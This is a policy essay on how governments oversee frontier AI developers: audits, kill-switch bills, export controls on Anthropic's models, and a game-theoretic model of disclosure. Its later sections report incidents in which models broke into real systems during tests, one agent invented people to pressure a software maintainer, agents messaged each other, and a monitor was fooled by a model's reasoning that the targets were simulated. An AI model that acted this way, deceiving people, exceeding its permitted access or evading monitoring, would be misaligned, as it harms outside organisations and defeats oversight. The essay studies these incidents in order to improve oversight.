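Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and the copy it must send to state officials is also redacted. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a tougher plan. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, evaluators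 would publish their own reviews, comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and remain largely free to voice other concerns.

A developer could instead follow a federal rule that Illinois accepts as equivalent, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. The White House Accord would probably not qualify because it only recommends an outside auditor.

### Who could do the audits

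California has to publish its criteria by the start of the year in which Illinois's first audits are due, so some developers will probably have to choose an auditor before California has designated any. Bramwell (2026) complains in a column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) had proposed a market in AI audits a year earlier, in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, and admitted the same problem. They warned of "audit and process theater", in which auditors complete the paperwork but learn little about the system.

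Accounting and security-assessment firms know how to test a company's internal controls. They can confirm that staff ran a test on the logged date and that the right manager saw the result. Technical evaluators such as METR can better judge whether the test would have found a dangerous ability. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that frontier audits need both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies a firm to assess everything. An accounting firm could meet Illinois's competence rule by hiring evaluators, but its lead auditor would then sign off on technical judgements he or she might not be able to check.

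Desai also criticises the accord for not defining who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The gap is real, and Wheeler made a similar objection. The minimum qualifications Desai recommends call for some caution, though, because her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from them.

Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in one. Ball suggests requiring overseers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off overseers' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each rule would make overseers more independent but also harder to staff, since accreditation would not create more experts.

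The small number of customers is a harder problem. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose about a third of its income from this work by offending one of them, however good its accreditation. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. With an amendment, it could fairly easily reduce auditors' dependence on developers by collecting the audit fees in the same way and choosing the auditors itself.

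## The case for direct government control

An auditor can find a fault, but someone else has to act on it. If a developer is about to release a model that could help thousands of people break into hospital computers, supporters of direct control want an official who can stop the release that day, even if the company objects. They doubt that talks or fines are enough for a system this dangerous, because the damage would come before any penalty and executives racing their rivals will find reasons to think the risk is small.

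The proposals range from requiring government approval before a model's release to banning the most powerful models. The US government adopted none of them in 2026, but it forced two models offline and persuaded another developer to limit a launch. Those events are the best evidence so far of how direct control works in practice.

### Approval before release

Most proposals for approval borrow from drug regulation. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials. By the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, was suggesting that officials vet AI models "just like an FDA drug". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) supports mandatory review because a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that refuses to take part.

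The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug has a known formula, while a model may behave differently after further training or when connected to other software. Just Security's answer is to begin with cybersecurity, where tests have fairly clear results because the model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. Experts find it much harder to agree on whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon.

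Testing what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank, is a sensible place to start. But whether the model is safe to release also depends on how easily users can get around its safeguards and on what attackers can already do with other tools. The June 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic was about safeguards, and an approving agency would need a rule for judging those too.

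The agency would also need a lot of staff. At OpenAI's 2025 pace of releases, it would be testing one or two of the company's models at any time if each notable model required a 30-day review, and four or five if the review took 90 days. A capability threshold would exempt many models from review. Approval before release would miss models that a developer uses only internally, which is why Amodei wants officials to be able to block training runs and internal deployment as well.

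### Stopping a model already in use

An emergency power would not affect most releases. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent in testing had hacked a start-up, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. CISA, an agency within the department, could order developers to install the means to slow or shut down their models.

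CyberScoop warns that the problem won't be simple to fix. An off switch in OpenAI's data centre would stop the copies running there, but not stolen copies or models whose weights had been published. It would also cut off a hospital that relied on the model for its own defence. Someone at CISA, which has fewer staff than before, would have to recognise the emergency in time.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana also has an AI Kill Switch bill. Florida has instead asked a court to step in against OpenAI. Going to court is slower than sending a letter from the federal government, but it is much harder to abuse because a judge normally hears the company before making a lasting order and gives reasons that a higher court can review.

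### A state-led project

In a 2024 paper, Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint project with companies. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than development led by large technology companies or by one state. Access to advanced chips would give allies and companies a reason to join.

A government that helped train a model would not have to ask a developer what the model could do. But the state would be checking its own work. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Inspectors of an AI project that had spent $200 billion on hardware would face similar pressure to approve the result. The companies' engineers would probably still do most of the technical work, so officials would still depend on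 them, despite working more closely with them. China might also see an allied project as a weapons programme and speed up its own.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw AI that far surpasses people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

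A ban would spare officials from deciding how safe a system must be, but they would still have to decide which systems it covers. If the list of precursor traits is too short, developers can complete almost every step but the last, and if it is too long, the ban covers ordinary products. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is easier to defend but hard to enforce, because AI already writes much of the developers' code and no obvious line separates a useful programming tool from a system that builds its successor.

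### Could governments still stop it later?

These powers are useful only if governments can still enforce them when needed. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose that ability and should prepare now, even if they see no need for a halt yet. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

The argument starts from the claim that halting frontier AI development would require states to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce the limit, they would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also have to restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let rival states inspect all these measures. People could keep using existing models.

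Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to find than the use of a finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a handful can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters once a dangerous model exists.

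Better training methods would gradually weaken the limit. If a dangerous model takes *C* operations to train today, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes *C* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. If *C* is 10<sup>26</sup>, California's threshold, and *r* is 3, the same model needs about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after three years, which is below the EU's threshold. If *r* is 60, the requirement falls below the EU's threshold in about seven months, and after three years a single H100 could train the model in a week or two. A limit might therefore stay effective for many years or very few, unless governments also restricted the research.

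Some of these losses would be easier to reverse than others. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind. It would be difficult to gather up chips that smugglers and small buyers had scattered around the world, and almost impossible to take back a published training method or a released model. Barnett therefore wants governments to:

- find out where existing chips are, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work
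- steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips
- stop chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspection
- require developers to report their models' abilities, their hardware and any incidents, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants
- begin exchanging information between the United States and China

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would apply in any year, so it doesn't show how much a government should give up now. Incident reporting would be a small burden and would be useful even if a halt never happened. Requiring chips to stop working when they can't prove their location is a much bigger step, because whoever ran the system could switch off other people's computers, and foreign buyers would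 have good reason to look for another supplier.

A less demanding version of the argument doesn't depend on planning for a halt. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build institutional capacity aggressively because transformative AI may arrive within a decade and its risks are so uncertain. A government would also need that capacity to supervise auditors or enforce a code of practice.

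### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

The US government's first confrontation with a frontier developer in 2026 was over a contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk.

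Laws on supply chain risk exist mainly to keep saboteurs, such as a supplier that hides a back door in a router, out of military systems. By April, MeriTalk reported, the supply chain risk label had shut Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts and barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic could still work for other agencies while it fought the government in court.

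The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. She found evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). She struck the designation down on 27 August, noting that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after labelling it, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

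The Washington case had the opposite outcome. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might draw new red lines, and that the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use a milder measure. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a government that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider milder measures first. Axios reports both arguments in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 25 September the court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to block national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

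That fear is plausible. A developer can change a model through an update, and an officer might find out only when it refused a task. But the label also punished a company for the limits it had sought in a negotiation, and other developers saw this happen. The Center for American Progress (2026) points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

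### Executive Order 14409

The White House concluded from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, that it needed to see such models before release. Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in the race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models with advanced cyber abilities. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies must build a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director must decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run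 critical infrastructure. They may also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order's legal basis is the president's authority over federal agencies. A president can order the NSA to design a test but generally can't impose duties on a private company unless a statute allows it. The text states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. So a developer could lawfully refuse to take part, but it would have no claim under the order if officials treated it unfairly.

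The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected within a week that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A decent reason for keeping the benchmark secret is that a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, including who decides, how quickly, and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

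### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos. Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

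David Sacks gave the government's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of the new order. CIA director John Ratcliffe later compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. If officials believed that anyone with an internet connection could now use Fable as a cyber weapon, they could hardly have waited months for a public rule.

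In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

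Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the government hasn't published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for withdrawing the model needs more explanation than Kessler gave.

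### Is an answer an export?

BIS can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said a letter didn't need the interdepartmental review required for a licence application.

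Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to apply these provisions to every foreigner in the world.

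Export controls also may not cover remote use of a model at all. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer. Inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the weights or source code has probably not received the technology. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

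The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access to a model may therefore eventually give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay points out that engineers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests another basis: certain answers, such as working attack code, may themselves be controlled technology. That argument would support an order restricting those answers better than one restricting the whole model. Rozenshtein still considers the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain.

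Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, so judges may never rule on either argument.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June by allowing a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic also promised government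 testers earlier access, staff to work alongside them and significant computing power. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, but the government got a broader set in 18 days than its testing agreements had produced.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman said the company didn't consider the process optimal. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

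No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days or to get permission at the end. But it is hard to regard the path in the June order as optional after Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

The administration finished the order's voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on developers sharing their models with it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

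| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk | Two statutes on government suppliers | The statutes |
| 2 June | Offered developers a review of up to 30 days | The president's authority over agencies | The order, but not its benchmark |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | General rules that BIS had not previously applied to remote access |
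| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | None, since OpenAI agreed | OpenAI's announcement |
| August | Finished the voluntary framework | The June order | Nothing |

### Why critics call it de facto licensing

Conner also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes much of what Trump does. He argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to everyone, although Congress never explicitly gave them that power.

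A defender of the administration could point out that OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but a better test is whether a developer could reasonably expect to be better off refusing. OpenAI could not expect that after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for over two weeks. The term "de facto licensing" therefore seems fair for models with strong cyber abilities. It less clearly fits other frontier models, since the order deals only with cyber abilities.

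The objection about favouritism is harder to assess. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the controls, and Hegseth publicly celebrated them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. When the government publishes neither its test nor its evidence, outsiders can't tell an honest security decision from a grudge. This secrecy also hurts the administration, because it can't show that it acted fairly.

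Members of both parties raised related concerns at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

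The US government had the power to cut off hundreds of millions of users from a leading model within hours, but it had no published test for when to do so, no set procedure and no clear route of appeal. These gaps are easier to fix than a shortage of engineers. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which models need a licence.

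Either approach would need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, since no developer can prevent them all. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule requiring perfect control might leave no useful frontier models. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

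A scale written by developers may be too lenient, and officials would need enough expertise to correct it. But such a scale would have helped in June, when Commerce and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the first of those scores. Commerce could have named the score that justified withdrawal, and Anthropic could have shown an independent tester or a judge why it disagreed. The order could still have taken effect immediately, and a hearing within ten days would have come about a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

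## Whether governments can learn enough from companies

The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials who deal with frontier AI often start from information a company already has. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect companies to share it, while supporters of binding law expect them to withhold anything that would be expensive to disclose, and want governments to have the power to compel disclosure. Some sceptics doubt that officials could evaluate the information in either case.

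Whether companies will talk freely depends on how far their interests differ from the public's. In a well-known economic model, honest communication breaks down quickly as that difference grows.

### What a biased adviser can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, studies "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. Suppose the risk from a new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses a strictness between 0 and 1 and wants it to equal the risk. The company wants strictness to be 0.2 lower than the risk, because delays cost it money while other people would suffer much of the harm. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness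 and the strictness that side prefers.

A company that wants looser rules than the regulator does can't credibly report its exact risk. If the risk is 0.7 and the regulator believes whatever it hears, the company will say 0.5 and get exactly the strictness it wants. A regulator who expects this will add 0.2 to every report, so the company will say 0.3 instead, and exact figures will soon carry no information.

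A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is below or above some dividing line *x*. If it says "below", the regulator's best response is the middle of that range, *x*/2. If it says "above", the best response is (1 + *x*)/2. For both messages to be honest, a company whose risk is exactly *x* must not care which one it sends. Its preferred strictness, *x* − 0.2, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

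*x* − 0.2 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = 0.9.

The company can credibly say whether its risk is "below 0.9" or "above 0.9", and the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.45 or 0.95 respectively. A company with a risk of 0.8 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is closer to 0.45, so it truthfully says "below". A company with a risk of 0.95 would like 0.75, which is closer to 0.95, so it truthfully says "above". At this bias, the company cannot credibly use three or more distinct messages.

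The regulator therefore can't tell a harmless model from one with a risk of 0.85. Without a message, its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce it to (0.9³ + 0.1³)/12, or about 0.061, which is only about a quarter less. A bias of 0.1 would move the dividing line to 0.7 and cut the loss to 0.031. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the line reaches 1 and the company can convey nothing.

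The company loses from this too. Its own average loss is 0.101 with the two messages, compared with 0.04 if it could get the regulator to believe the exact truth. Even a selfish developer may therefore gain by letting outsiders check its claims.

Regulators meet the same companies repeatedly, which helps because a developer caught understating one risk will have trouble being believed about the next. But regulators don't know how strongly a company is biased toward understating risk. That bias probably grows when a rival is about to release a better model, so private briefings are likely to be least informative then.

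### What checking changes

Now suppose the company holds evidence that it can hide but not fake, such as test results that an outsider can reproduce. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a suspicious listener can then learn almost everything. If every company stayed silent, the regulator would assume an average risk of 0.5, so a company with a risk of 0.3 would rather prove it. Once the safer companies have shown their results, the regulator would assume an average risk of about 0.75 among those still silent, so a company at 0.6 has reason to disclose too. This continues until only the company with the most dangerous model has nothing to gain from disclosure.

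Occasional inspections can also deter companies from lying in their reports, and the calculation is the same as for fines. In the example, a successful lie saves the company at most 0.04, so if inspectors have a one-in-five chance of discovering it, any penalty above 0.2 would deter the lie.

But a company's silence is suspicious only if the regulator knows that the company has evidence to hide. A developer that never ran a test can honestly say that it has no results. A developer can also stay silent about a model that officials don't suspect exists, which could realistically happen if the model is only used internally.

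### Models that never leave the building

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat AI models used inside the companies that develop them: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. Kwon and Casper consider internal models riskier in some ways than public ones. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let models edit the company's code or start training runs.

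The rules are often unclear about which internal uses they cover. California and New York both want developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines the word, so a developer whose engineers rely on a model every day could still call it a research project.

Another weakness is that assessments can go out of date. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model may be much more capable, although no single change looked important. Under the European rules and those of the two states, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to report. The states require summaries only once a quarter, and the model may change many times in between.

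Kwon and Casper's most serious finding is that those summaries give California and New York the developer's conclusions about the risks of internal use, but not the test data or logs behind them. Neither law provides a way to verify the conclusions. In Europe, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The Senate bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York partly solves that problem by making large developers register, though the register doesn't list their internal models.

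Kwon and Casper studied the texts of these rules, not how regulators apply them, so some of the gaps may be smaller in practice. They argue, for example, that the EU Act probably covers a model that a company connects to its own tools and uses inside the EU. Even so, the AI Office would lack the detailed report it needs to enforce the Act's duties. Regulators could demand the underlying data and continuous logs instead of summaries. They would then need secure computers and staff able to interpret the material, and developers would worry about leaks of trade secrets. Banking and nuclear regulators have dealt with similar worries for decades, so concerns about secrecy justify designing the access carefully but don't justify giving it up.

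### When officials can't judge what they see

More disclosure helps only if the people receiving it can understand it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that they increasingly can't when the systems are the most capable ones. The paper's easy case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but COMPAS is a simple statistical tool that any competent statistician could assess if a law forced the company to disclose how it works.

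Other obstacles are harder to remove. The US Food and Drug Administration could understand any one of the more than 1,250 medical devices using AI that it has authorised, but it has trouble keeping up with them all. European standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications that few citizens can follow. Nobody can count a model's abilities the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, and a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

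Disclosure fails altogether in Rost's two worst cases. In the first, a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. Rost reports that frontier models can recognise tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy. In the second, a developer writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so no outsider can use the information.

Rost scored six oversight arrangements by himself, using his own framework, and presents the results as hypotheses. He also acknowledges that the arrangements with the worst scores have the weakest legal powers and oversee the most capable models, so the scores can't show which factor explains the poor results. An outside examiner with legal powers would largely solve the familiar problem of developers assessing their own models, but models that behave differently when tested are a newer and harder problem.

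Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports Rost on that point. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts falsely stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. In their written reasoning, the models repeatedly called the targets simulated, and Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

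Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, after its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its attack with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but generally kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. One of its newer automated monitors would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

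An official with the complete transcripts in July could easily have made the same mistake as the developer. But Anthropic corrected the mistake by experimenting on the model itself. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A regulator with access to the models could run similar comparisons without trusting what the models wrote about their beliefs. Rost's argument is therefore a stronger objection to disclosure of documents than to access to models.

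### A British test that went further than planned

Governments already have some of that access. In 2026, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Another test that summer revealed, partly by accident, more about how models behave.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two practice networks that the institute uses for hacking exercises. Staff carried out 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full capabilities, staff gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

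In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but they said several cases had come close to causing it.

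The numbers don't show how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the exercise seem impossible to solve by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without such mistakes. The institute doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Even so, government testers had observed deception of real people that they had never seen before and that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not prepared anyone for. They didn't need to understand the model's thinking to notice it, because on 28 July ordinary security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

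But the agents had been active since 25 July, and the AI Security Institute had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Government testers can find things that developers miss, but they can also cause the kinds of accidents they are testing for. The institute has since tightened its controls. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

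### Who found out, and when

The incidents of 2026 offer a fair way to compare how a government might learn about danger. In each, a model that was supposed to be taking a test entered, or tried to enter, a real outside system. The table covers five of these incidents.

| Developer or tester | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
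| Anthropic, three other models | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, German website | May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI | When Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July, after unauthorised internet access from 26 May | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | UK AISI, on 28 July | 4 August |

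The longest series of warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the security team opened an investigation, blocked one route and rebuilt the affected software. The team's leaders did not know that the agents had been messaging each other, and the tests resumed.

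Hugging Face's own staff and software then detected and stopped the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the attack. For most of that time OpenAI could not have told the government what had happened, because its leaders didn't know. A duty to disclose would not have fixed that without better monitoring inside the company.

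OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, which a confidential report might not have done. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, because the first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Google, like Meta before it, confirmed an incident of its own in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

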